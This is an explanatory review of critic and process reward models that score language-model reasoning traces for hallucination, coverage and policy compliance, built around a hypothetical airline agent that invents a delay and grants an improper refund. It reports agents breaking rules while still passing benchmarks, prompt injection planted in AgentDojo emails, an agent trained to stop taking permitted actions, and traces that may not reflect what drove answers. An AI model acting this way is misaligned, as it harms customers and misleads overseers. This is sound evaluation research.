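# Specialised critic models for evaluating reasoning traces

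## What is a reasoning trace, and what does a critic model do with it?

A reasoning trace is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. A critic is a second model trained to score the trace or point out errors in it. Developers use critics to choose among several attempts at a problem, to filter training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys all three uses. A judge does similar work without special training, as a general language model prompted to evaluate the trace. Many papers call a critic a reward model or a verifier, and some call a prompted judge a critic.

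The division of a trace into steps is partly a matter of convention. Most researchers split the text at blank lines. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and counted dozens to more than a hundred steps per mathematics solution from small Qwen3 models, and hundreds to more than a thousand with the models' extended "thinking" mode on. But blank lines don't mark steps consistently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that some models put breaks in the middle of a thought while others put several inferences in one paragraph, so they had another model redo the breaks before human annotators saw the text.

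An airline's customer-service agent makes a convenient example. A customer asks for a refund and for a connecting flight to be moved. The record shows a delay of 2 hours 10 minutes. The airline's rules require an identity check and allow refunds only from 3 hours. The agent's trace has five steps:

1. It confirms the customer's identity.
2. It states that the flight was 4 hours late.
3. It cites the refund rule, correctly.
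4. It issues the refund.
5. It closes the case.

The 4-hour delay is a hallucination, the refund violates policy, and the forgotten connecting flight is a gap in coverage. Each is a failure on a different aspect, which is a quality that can be scored separately. The case also produces a reply to the customer and a log of actions, and critics exist for those too. The log would show a refund and no rebooking, but it might not include the 4-hour claim. Results on logs or answers are therefore weak evidence about traces.

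### Scoring the outcome and scoring each step

An outcome reward model gives one verdict on the whole attempt, usually the probability that the final answer is correct. It is easy to train because someone only has to check the answer, but it misses flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer, which is common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level mathematics annotate 3,400 solutions from twelve language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a flawed step on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These figures date from 2024 and the models have long been superseded, so the percentages are out of date, but step-level critics exist because a correct answer can still come from flawed reasoning.

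A process reward model (PRM) is a critic that scores each step of a trace separately. Engineers usually put a marker after every step. The critic is a language model that processes text from left to right, so its score at a marker depends only on the problem and the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the model's raw values for "Yes" and "No" as the next word at the marker, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the share for "Yes" as the score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a blank line as the marker and feeds the model's internal state at that point into a small added classifier, which returns the probability that the trace already contains an error. The design also applies to agents that use tools. *ToolComp* (2025) compares one marker per action cycle with three or four markers inside each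 cycle.

Training then needs a label for each step, whether from people, from other models or from repeated sampling. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives in this form:

L = −E [ Σᵢ ( yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if step i is correct and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the critic's predicted probability that step i is correct, given the problem and all earlier steps. The sum runs over the labelled steps of one trace, and E is the average over the training traces. Suppose the label on the 4-hour claim is 0. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of −log 0.1, about 2.30, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.11. Training adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the total loss.

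The meaning of a score of 0.9 depends on the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats it as the probability that the step is correct, and notes that other work treats it as the probability that the partial trace will end in a correct answer. Li and colleagues use the second meaning. The two meanings give different scores for step 3 of the refund trace. The step cites the rule accurately, so it scores high on correctness, but the trace is unlikely to reach a proper outcome because an earlier step states a false delay. Jia and colleagues object to outcome-based step labels because the score reflects what tends to happen after the step, which makes the actual error hard to locate.

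Most PRM work labels steps only up to the first error. This convention comes from mathematics, but it also matters for critics of separate aspects. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the later algebra may be valid and still rest on a wrong number, so those steps are hard to label as correct or incorrect. Stopping at the first error is sensible for an equation, but in the refund example it discards most of what the airline would want to know. The first error is at step 2, so a critic trained or tested only on first errors gets no credit for detecting the refund or the forgotten flight. The forgotten flight would be hard to label in any case, because no step contains it.

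### Critics that write out their objections

A score of 0.1 on step 2 shows a reviewer where to look but doesn't explain what is wrong. Other critics produce a critique, a text that identifies an error and explains it, such as "the record gives a delay of 2 h 10 min". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, finds these critics easier to interpret than those that return only a number, because they give the reasons for each judgment.

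The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-4 and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). It critiqued answers, mostly Python code, rather than reasoning traces. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded an explanation of each bug. They then ranked competing critiques of the altered code, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that would rank highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

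CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than the human reviewers did. Longer critiques were more likely to include both the real bug and a spurious one. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by rewarding longer or shorter critiques as the model generated them, but they did not know which balance was best. Later developers have targeted invented defects directly. According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, has a "meta-verifier" that penalises them.

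Newer critics mix the two designs. StepWiser (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reasons in text about each step before it gives a verdict, and its developers trained it by reinforcement learning instead of on a fixed set of labelled examples. They call it a judge, but it counts as a critic here because it has had special training. It is not settled whether the writing makes a critic more accurate. Liu and colleagues conclude that writing critics typically beat score-only critics built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, but take longer. The textbook reports that writing critics tend to trail on benchmarks for reward models. Those benchmarks include general preferences between chat answers, so both findings may be right.

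### One general score, several outputs or several critics

Both designs leave open how many qualities a critic should report on. There are three arrangements to compare.

The simplest output is one general score. A single critic gives the refund trace, say, 0.3 for overall quality or correctness. The score is easy to compare with a threshold or use as a reward, but a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the agent made up a fact or forgot a request.

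A multi-output critic is one trained model that returns a separate score or label for each of several aspects, such as 0.1 for freedom from hallucination, 0.5 for coverage and 0.2 for policy compliance. The outputs share nearly all of the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues describe two such critics, BiRM and DuaShepherd, each with two output heads. One head predicts whether a step is correct, and the other predicts its potential to lead to a correct solution. Both outputs concern correctness rather than hallucination or coverage, but the models are built the same way.

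In the remaining arrangement, each aspect has its own specialised critic, trained to detect only errors of that aspect, or even only one type of error. The hallucination critic would compare the 4-hour claim with the record but would not check the connecting flight. Three such critics have three sets of parameters and may have been trained on three sets of labels. If they find more errors than one general critic, the extra parameters or data could be the cause, so a fair test has to give both sides the same total parameters and training data.

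### Measuring what a critic finds

Four measures recur in the evidence. Recall is the share of real errors that a critic flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound traces or steps that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines two such figures into one score.

If a critic reviews 200 traces, half of them flawed, and flags 80 of the flawed traces and 40 of the sound ones, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 40%. Its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%. The ordinary F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 73%.

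Tests of step errors use another F1 under the same name. In ProcessBench a critic must name the earliest flawed step or report that there is none, and F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed traces and its accuracy on sound ones. If the critic above named the right step in all 80 cases, its accuracies are 80% and 60%, and

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 68.6%.

A critic that flags every trace gets a step-error F1 of zero, because its accuracy on sound traces is zero. When errors are rare, ordinary F1 falls but step-error F1 does not. Suppose a critic checks 1,000 traces, 100 of them flawed, and raises 80 true alarms and 360 false ones. Its precision is 18% and its ordinary F1 is 30%, but its step-error F1 is still 68.6%. A customer-service team could therefore get mostly false alarms from a critic with a respectable benchmark score.

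On ProcessBench, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels reached an average F1 of 56.5%, while the best open PRM from elsewhere reached 42.1%. Two general reasoning models used as judges scored higher, with QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5% and OpenAI's o1-mini at 87.9%. Both judges are now obsolete, but their results show why any specialised critic should be compared with a strong, well-prompted general model, which may be better. ProcessBench provides little evidence about individual aspects because annotators marked the first error without recording its type, so there is no separate recall for hallucinations or omissions.

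Recall also depends on whether we count traces or errors. A critic that flags only the 4-hour claim in the flawed refund trace has a recall of 100% if we count traces, but only one in three if we count errors, because the trace contains three. Lowering the critic's threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms, so a higher recall is weak evidence of a better critic unless we know the false-positive rates.

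### What the text of a trace does not show

All of these critics work on written text, which may not show what drove the model to its answer. Du and colleagues measured how large the gap between the text and the model's actual reasoning can be. They defined a step's importance as how much it changes the probability that the model reaches the answer it eventually gave. To estimate this, they had the model continue 50 times from each point in a trace and compared how often it reached that answer from just before and just after the step. They counted a step as consequential if it shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

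The wording of a sentence can reveal little about its effect. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup changed nothing, but a similar sentence about whether point A was misplaced uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked judges to rate the importance of steps from the text, and trained critics to do the same. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in solutions from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, so they scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, where chance is also about 0.02. Because the importance values are estimates, even perfect ratings would reach only about 0.5 to 0.6. The best judge scored a ninth of that ceiling on mathematics problems like those in the critics' training data. The trained critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a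 wrong answer, roughly half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those that ended in a right one. Du and colleagues concede that some of the success on wrong answers may come easily, because the consequential step in those solutions is often the one that states the answer.

A further experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint pointing to one answer. Without the hint, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step, meaning a single step that moved the answer. With the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces had such a step.

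The study tested small models, mostly on mathematics, and it measured the importance of steps, not their correctness. A step can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance if the model was bound to reach the same answer anyway. So the study does not show that critics fail to find errors. A hallucination critic can check the 4-hour claim against the record whatever role the claim played. But it cannot establish from the trace whether the agent issued the refund because of the false delay, or would have issued it anyway and wrote down a delay that fitted.

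## What counts as a hallucination, a gap in coverage or a policy violation?

A critic has to compare the trace with something outside it to score any of the three aspects. A hallucination is a statement in the trace that the available evidence contradicts or does not support, so the critic needs the evidence. Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the trace addresses, so the critic needs a list of requirements. Policy compliance means that the trace follows every written rule that applies to the case, so the critic needs the rules and the facts of the case.

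| Aspect | Formula | What the critic needs besides the trace | Score of the refund trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | supported claims ÷ checkable claims | the evidence | 2/3 |
| Coverage | requirements dealt with ÷ requirements | the list of requirements | 1/2 |
| Policy compliance | 1 if the trace keeps every applicable rule, otherwise 0 | the rules and the facts of the case | 0 |

### Scoring the refund trace by hand

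The airline agent's trace contains three checkable claims: the customer's identity is confirmed, the flight was 4 hours late, and refunds start at a delay of 3 hours. The rulebook supports the refund claim, but the flight record contradicts the 4-hour claim. If the log shows the identity check, the identity claim is also supported and the score is two out of three. Steps 4 and 5 are actions, so they aren't counted.

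The critic's verdict depends on what counts as evidence. If the customer had complained of a four-hour delay and the critic treated the complaint as evidence, all three claims would have support. If the critic had no source for the delay, it could call the claim about the delay unsupported but not false. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) discusses this problem for models that reason over knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as linked entities. It argues that developers should declare the evidence set openly, because the entities, period and sources it covers determine what "supported" means. It also warns that retrieved material can be on topic and still fail to support a particular inference.

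Scoring a trace by its share of accurate claims treats all claims as equal. If an agent makes three claims and bases a refund on the one that is false, a claim about a delay, its score is 2 out of 3. Adding thirty accurate remarks about the booking would raise the score to 32 out of 33, or 97%, but the refund would still be based on the false claim. An agent that wrote down no claims would have no hallucinations, which is one reason to score coverage as well.

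The customer made two requests and the agent dealt with one, so coverage is 1/2. The refund counts as dealt with even though the agent should have refused it, because coverage records only whether the agent took up the request. The wrong decision already counts against policy compliance. Someone who reads "dealt with" as "resolved correctly" would score the trace 0/2. Adding "explain the decision to the customer" to the list of items to cover would change the denominator, so two coverage critics can give the same trace different scores if their lists differ.

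Two rules apply to the case. The agent kept the one on identity checks and broke the one on refunds, so the trace does not comply. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, give compliance a formal definition. Their system, also called interwhen, checks an agent's reasoning against written rules while the agent is still working. Each rule π is a function that takes the trace up to step k, written τ≤k, and returns true, false or unknown. Unknown means that the trace does not yet contain enough information to decide. A trace complies with a policy Π if

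πⱼ(τ≤k) ≠ false, for every rule πⱼ in Π and every step k.

The refund rule returns "unknown" through step 3, because the agent has not refunded anything yet, and "false" at step 4. The condition covers every step, so reversing the refund at step 5 would not make the trace compliant.

Bhat and colleagues also compute a compliance score, the share of rules that the trace satisfies, which here is 1/2. A trace can score below 1 without violating any rule. For example, a rule about unaccompanied children might stay unknown throughout the refund case, so the trace would neither violate nor satisfy it. Counting only applicable rules avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which rules apply.

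Compliance is also separate from success at the task. Bhat and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service cases. One of its rules requires an agent to make certain checks before changing a customer's mobile data plan. The benchmark's accuracy score depends only on whether the agent makes the right change, so an agent can skip the checks and still get full marks.

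### Where the critic gets its facts

A policy critic that compares the 4-hour delay in step 2 of the trace with the 3-hour limit finds no violation. If it uses the flight record instead, the delay is 2 hours 10 minutes, which is under the limit, so it flags the refund. One false delay can therefore be flagged twice, as a hallucination at step 2 and a policy violation at step 4. Adding up the flags would give two errors, although a correct delay at step 2 would probably have prevented both.

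In interwhen, the state extractor supplies such values to rule-checking code. It reads tool calls and their outputs directly where they exist, and otherwise prompts the language model to pick the values out of the trace. Bhat and colleagues guarantee that any final answer satisfies all the checks, barring extraction errors. But a model that extracts "4 hours" from step 2 has made no extraction error, because the trace does give that figure. The only protection against a wrong figure in the trace is to take the delay from the flight record. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using mechanical checks, such as replaying an agent's tool calls, instead of judging whether a step looks plausible, wherever possible. Repeating the flight lookup would return the real delay.

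Prompted judges run the same risk. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDSAFE, a method for producing traces that reason about safety policies. Language-model agents take turns revising a trace and an answer to a user's request under five policies, on topics such as fraud and physical harm. A refiner agent then removes repetitive, deceptive or policy-breaking thoughts. The team used 5,000 prompts from a dataset of mostly harmful requests and had Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, grade the results from 1 to 5.

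Their rubrics for faithfulness make three comparisons:

- Trace with policy: does the reasoning follow the rules?
- Answer with policy: does the reply follow the rules?
- Answer with trace: does the reply match the reasoning?

A grade of 1 means the text contradicts or ignores what it should follow, and a 5 means it complies without deviation. Traces from a single model averaged 3.85 for following the policies, and AIDSAFE's averaged 4.27. The answers barely differed, at 4.85 and 4.91, so grading only the answers would have missed most of the improvement. Answers matched their traces almost perfectly with both methods.

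The rubric template gives the judge the policies, the user's query and the trace, but no record of facts. That is reasonable for harmful requests, where the judge mainly needs the query. It would be a serious gap for the refund trace, because the judge would see a 4-hour delay, a 3-hour limit and a refund, and could fairly award a 5. A separate rubric grades how complete the trace is, but the judge gets no list of requirements and has to work out from the query what is missing.

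The grades warrant some caution. On the same prompts, the score for the traces' adherence to policy fell from 4.31 to 4.27 after the refiner's edits, although Kumarage and colleagues credit the refiner with improving adherence. The refiner may have cut sound reasoning, or the judge may give higher scores to traces that mention more rules.

### Why omissions are hard to locate

A reviewer can check the 4-hour claim in step 2 against the flight record, but the forgotten connecting flight doesn't appear in any step. A critic that scores each step separately could score them all accurately and still miss the omission.

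Timing makes this harder, because after step 3 the agent had done nothing about the connecting flight but could still have done so later. Bhat and colleagues count a broken rule as an error from the step that breaks it, but an unmet request only once the agent drops it or stops work.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for diagnosing failed agent runs that must attach every error, including omissions, to a step. The system accepts an error only with exact quotations of both the faulty text and the instruction or earlier fact that it conflicts with. Its checklist locates an omission either in a plan that permanently drops a required sub-task or in a step that declares the work finished while a requirement is still unmet. A plan that postpones a sub-task does not count as an error.

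By this convention, annotators mark the forgotten flight as an error at step 5, where the agent closes the case. That makes a poor training label on its own, because "Case closed" is the right last step in thousands of other traces. A critic can only tell whether it is right by checking the trace against the customer's requests. Whether a prompted judge does this may depend on whether the prompt asks about omissions.

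### How the three aspects fit the research taxonomy

Researchers have mostly used other categories. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the field's criteria into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. An earlier version called factuality "groundedness". A step is factual if it is true to the question and any accompanying documents. It is valid if its inference contains no error, which many papers test by asking whether it follows from the earlier steps. It is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it presupposes, and it has utility if it helps to reach the correct final answer.

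One step can fail on several criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. If the documents give 1955, the statement fails on factuality. If earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, it also fails on validity.

Hallucination, in the narrow sense used for the refund trace, is a failure of factuality. Step 4 of that trace is valid because the refund follows from the delay in step 2 and the rule in step 3. Lee and Hockenmaier found that the most common definition of hallucination is wider. It covers nonsensical text as well as text unfaithful to its source, so it also includes failures of validity and coherence. Two papers that report recall for "hallucinations" may therefore have counted different errors.

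A coherence critic would miss the forgotten connecting flight, even though coverage and coherence seem similar. In the survey's example, removing a step from a correct solution leaves the next step valid, because a reader could work out the missing part, but incoherent, because it uses a result that no earlier step has given. Nothing later in the refund trace depends on the connecting flight, so omitting it doesn't make any later step incoherent.

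Utility comes closer to detecting such errors if we read it as the chance of reaching the correct outcome. If the refund had been proper, that chance would have fallen to zero at step 5, when the agent closed the case with a request still open. The score would show that something had gone wrong, but would not identify the type of error.

Policy compliance has no clear place among the four. An agent can break a rule without stating anything false or reasoning badly, and the skipped checks in τ²-bench show that breaking a rule need not change the outcome. Evidence about critics of mathematical reasoning, where validity is the main concern, is therefore least informative about policy compliance.

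### Checking the question, evidence and reasoning together

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) describes GraphRail, a system that audits search agents for both hallucinations and gaps in coverage. These agents alternate between reasoning and retrieving documents. GraphRail checks whether the retrieved evidence covers the question, whether the reasoning addresses the question, and whether the evidence supports the reasoning.

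GraphRail uses three small fine-tuned language models to turn the question, the documents and the reasoning into triples of entity, relation and entity, with a placeholder for anything the question leaves unknown. In the refund case, the question would become (flight, delay, ?), the record (flight, delay, 2 h 10 min) and the trace (flight, delay, 4 h). A program matches triples only if every known part scores at least 0.60 for similarity, so a strong match on one part cannot make up for a mismatch on another. It then compares the values. GraphRail is only partly a critic in the usual sense, because the trained models only extract the triples and fixed rules produce the verdict.

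Each requirement in the question receives one of six labels:

- Conflict: the reasoning and the evidence give different values, as with the 4-hour delay.
- Unsupported: the reasoning gives a value for which there is no evidence.
- Grounded: the evidence supports the reasoning.
- Unused: the agent retrieved the evidence, but its reasoning does not address the requirement.
- Open: the reasoning addresses the requirement without committing to an unsupported value.
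- Missing: neither the evidence nor the reasoning covers the requirement.

In an audit of a finished run, GraphRail checks the claims in each turn against the documents retrieved before that turn, so that later evidence cannot justify an earlier guess. It checks coverage only after the last turn, for the same reason that omissions are hard to locate. A run counts as flawed if it contains a conflicting or unsupported claim or a missing requirement. GraphRail records an unused requirement but does not treat it as an error, as would have happened if the airline's agent had looked up the connecting flight and then not used it.

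Jeon and colleagues tested GraphRail on 500 runs for every pairing of three agent frameworks with three sets of multi-step questions. Human annotators had labelled the runs, and each method had to classify whole runs as flawed or sound. GraphRail with its mid-sized extractor had a recall of 86.8% to 98.5%, while GPT-4.1-mini, prompted as a judge, had 31.8% to 62.2%. Two open verification models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better than GPT-4.1-mini but were mostly well below GraphRail.

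These recall figures make GraphRail look better than it is because they don't count false alarms. On HotpotQA, one of the question sets, its precision was only 58.1% for an agent called Search-R1. Jeon and colleagues' own failure analysis found that 45.2% of Search-R1's runs on this set had no error. If the same share holds in the test, 274 of the 500 runs were flawed and 226 were sound. GraphRail would then have caught about 263 of the flawed runs but also flagged about 190 of the sound ones, a false-positive rate of 84%. GPT-4.1-mini would have caught 154 flawed runs and wrongly flagged about 32 sound ones, a false-positive rate of 14%.

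F6, the main measure Jeon and colleagues use, does little to expose this. It is a variant of F1 that treats recall as six times as important as precision, and GraphRail has the highest score in every setting. But on the assumed error share, a rule that flags every Search-R1 run on HotpotQA would score 97.8, against GraphRail's 94.3, and the rule would also score higher on the other two question sets. Jeon and colleagues also report a single recall figure for all kinds of error, so we cannot tell how many gaps in coverage GraphRail found.

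Tests on running agents give some better evidence. Jeon and colleagues turned each diagnosis into a fixed message to the agent, such as a request to reconsider an unsupported claim. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Search-R1's share of exactly correct answers rose from 38.8% to 46.4% with the largest extractor. Its gains on the other datasets were smaller, and an agent built on the older ReAct framework got worse on two of the three. The experiment did not compare these messages with a generic "check your work" message, so it does not show that separate diagnoses caused the gains.

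### Which errors agents make in practice

Hallucination is the main problem for search agents. In Jeon and colleagues' analysis of Search-R1, the most common error on every question set was drawing the answer from an irrelevant document. Together with claims made without any evidence, this error accounted for between 51% and 64% of the flawed runs, depending on the set. A check of the final answer would miss many of these errors. Among runs that ended in a correct answer, 19.6% had a flawed trace on HotpotQA, 43.7% on MuSiQue and 55.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA. However, these tasks have no rulebook, so policy violations could not appear.

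Qi and colleagues collected 486 failed runs by agents that do have rules to follow, 400 from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The runs included the agents' reasoning, their actions and the responses they received. Annotators marked the critical error in each run, meaning the earliest step whose correction could have made the run succeed, and recorded what that step conflicted with.

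| What the critical error conflicts with | Customer service | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The task instructions | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| Earlier steps or tool outputs | 46.3% | 24.1% |
| The same step | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Conflicts with earlier steps or tool outputs are the closest match to hallucinations, though they also include errors such as retrying a failed action. Conflicts with the task instructions include both forbidden actions and dropped sub-tasks, so the table doesn't separate policy violations from gaps in coverage. Finer labels help a little. In the programming runs, 14.0% of critical errors had the label that Qi and colleagues' checklist uses only for plans that drop a required sub-task.

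A policy violation that starts in an agent's reasoning can later look like a different kind of error, as one of the airline cases shows. A customer wanted a business-class upgrade for no more than $200, but upgrading both flights would have cost $408. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for an extra $152, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. It then made several failed payment attempts before passing the customer to a human. A critic given only the action log could easily have classified the failure as a payment problem.

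The percentages are rough, since pairs of annotators agreed on the type of conflict in 68.9% of the customer-service runs and 52.4% of the programming runs. Like step labels that stop at the first error, the percentages also leave out later errors, because annotators marked only the earliest decisive one.

Most errors never become critical. In 50 failed runs from two other benchmarks, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 errors, about 7.6 per run, and only one in each run was critical. The agents later corrected 61.9% of the others. Under the definition above, a false claim is still a hallucination after the agent corrects it, so a critic could have high recall on hallucinations and still prevent few failures.

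## Where do the labels for each aspect come from?

To train a critic, developers need thousands of traces with the errors marked. People mark errors slowly, so most training sets rely on faster methods. Developers may have a model finish the trace many times and count the successes, use a stronger model to judge the trace, run a program that checks rules, or insert the errors themselves. All of these methods mislabel some steps, and counting successes cannot label policy compliance at all.

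### People, courts and regulators

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions that OpenAI released in 2023. Annotators marked each step as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that annotators had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to qualify, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

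Even so, a human label seems to be worth several automatic ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each critic on ProcessBench:

| Source of the labels | Training examples | Average step-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations (the public Math-Shepherd set) | 440,000 | 28.9% |
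| Continuations (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1% |
| A strong model, on the same 860,000 examples | 860,000 | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% |

Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so the advantage of human labels may partly reflect which solutions people labelled. When each critic instead had to pick the best of eight answers, the one with the team's own continuation labels came first, ahead of the human-labelled one. That test counts only final answers, so it can reward a critic for ignoring flawed steps.

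Human labels for policy compliance come in much smaller sets. To test PASTA, a system that checks documents against several policies, its developers hired three experts through a freelancing site. The experts rated 324 pairs, each made up of a policy article and a section of a model card (a document that describes an AI model) (*PASTA*, 2026). These labels are enough for a test but far too few to train a critic, and none of them cover reasoning traces.

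Some labels come from courts and regulators. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues built a dataset of 24,000 instances by turning court judgments into trees of the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions. A legal reasoning trace can then be scored on how many of the issues it covers. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which is about turning regulations into code, takes compliance labels from a commission's official rulings. Such labels are authoritative, but a ruling applies to a whole case and doesn't mark the step where someone's reasoning about it went wrong.

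### Labels from continuations

A continuation label needs only a problem with a known answer. A model finishes the problem several times from a given step, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer:

soft label of step t = (1/K) Σₖ 1[aₖ = a*]

K is the number of continuations, aₖ is the final answer of the k-th one and a* is the right answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375. The hard label is 1, because at least one continuation reached it. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels trained better critics once they had filtered out noisy examples.

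Labelling steps by sampling continuations doesn't require anyone to read the traces, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled about a million steps with eight continuations each, or some 8 million in total. They also found that such labels agreed with the human ones in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters agreed no more often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

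A flawed step gets a good label if the model completing the solution later corrects it, and a sound step gets a bad label if that model then makes a mistake. *SCAN* (2025) points out that these labels measure the completing model's chance of success. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses them only for the BiRM output head that predicts eventual success.

Xie and colleagues tried to repair the labels in two ways. First, a judge read each successful continuation and rejected it as evidence if it explicitly revised the step being labelled. This filter raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 69%. They then trained the critic over several rounds, replacing labels with the critic's scores where the two differed sharply. The critic's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4% with the raw labels to 44.3% with the judge's filter and 57.4% after the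 extra rounds.

The filter depends on the model writing its correction down. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on GSM8K problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of runs, although nothing in the text corrected the error. Labels based on continuations would often mark such a step as sound, and the judge would find no revision in the text.

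### Why continuation labels cannot teach policy compliance

The formula uses only the end of each run. Suppose the airline's agent skips the identity check, correctly declines the refund and moves the connecting flight. The booking ends up as it should, so if every continuation reaches that result, every step gets a label of 1. An agent that did check the customer's identity gets the same labels, and sampling more continuations won't distinguish the two agents. *PROBE* (2026), which describes how to train models to expose policy failures in agents, gives another example in which an agent changes something before the user has confirmed, which may not be apparent from the final reply.

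A developer could count a continuation as successful only if the whole run kept every rule. But that would require a way to check the rules, and the same check could label the offending step directly.

If breaking a rule always made the run fail, continuation labels would at least drop at the step where the rule was broken, though they wouldn't show why. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) counted how often agents broke a rule in a run that still succeeded. Some of the runs came from the airline tasks of τ²-bench, and others from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the emails, web pages and other material an agent reads may contain planted instructions.

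| Runs | Successes | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, training tasks | 570 | 71 (12.5%) |
| Airline, with a program blocking forbidden actions | 152 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Airline, without the blocking program | 189 | 10 (5.3%) |
| Airline, separate runs of Gemma-4-26B without it | 98 | 17 (17.3%) |

Only one of the 152 successes contained a violation, partly because a program refused forbidden actions during those runs. The airline benchmark also compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change often makes the task fail. The AgentDojo figure is too high. In 26 of the 71 runs, the action counted as a violation was one the user had asked for and the checking program had wrongly refused. Without them, 45 of the 570 successes broke a rule, or 7.9%. Continuation labels that used AgentDojo's success test would treat those 45 runs as good examples.

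### Programs that check rules

Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each group of AgentDojo tasks, because the benchmark has none, and took the labels from a program compiled from these policies. Each rule lists the tools it guards, a condition and the policy sentence it enforces. A rule can forbid a call either when its condition holds or unless it holds. The airline's refund rule, for example, would block the refund tool unless the flight record shows a delay of at least 3 hours. The program also tracks where each fact came from, so an instruction planted in an email does not count as the user's own words.

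Once such a program exists, labelling takes almost no effort. The program gives the same verdict every time and identifies both the broken rule and the call that broke it. However, it checks the log of actions and not the reasoning, so it misses false statements that lead to no action. Its mistakes are also systematic. If someone encodes a rule too strictly, every legitimate use of that action gets the same wrong label, as happened in the 26 runs. As a quick test before training, Yu recommends replaying ordinary runs through the program and looking for requested actions that it rejects.

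Yu used the labels to train an agent, Qwen3-8B, rather than a critic, but the experiment shows what the labels add to knowing whether a run succeeded. On AgentDojo tasks held out from training, 37.2% of the original agent's runs contained a violation. Yu then trained the agent on pairs of runs, one preferred and one rejected. When the rejected runs contained violations, the rate fell to 10.3%. When the rejected runs had failed without violations, it fell only to 31.9%. The gap remained when both methods used the same number of pairs. The same program supplied the labels and measured the result, so its encoding mistakes affect both.

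Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding actions it needed to take. In the one training run that Yu broke down by task, success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something fell from 64.3% to zero, because the agent had stopped creating calendar entries. Yu concludes that the training data must show each guarded action in both permitted and forbidden circumstances. A critic could learn the same kind of shortcut. If every refund in its training set is improper, it can get every label right by flagging the word "refund".

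### Strong models as annotators

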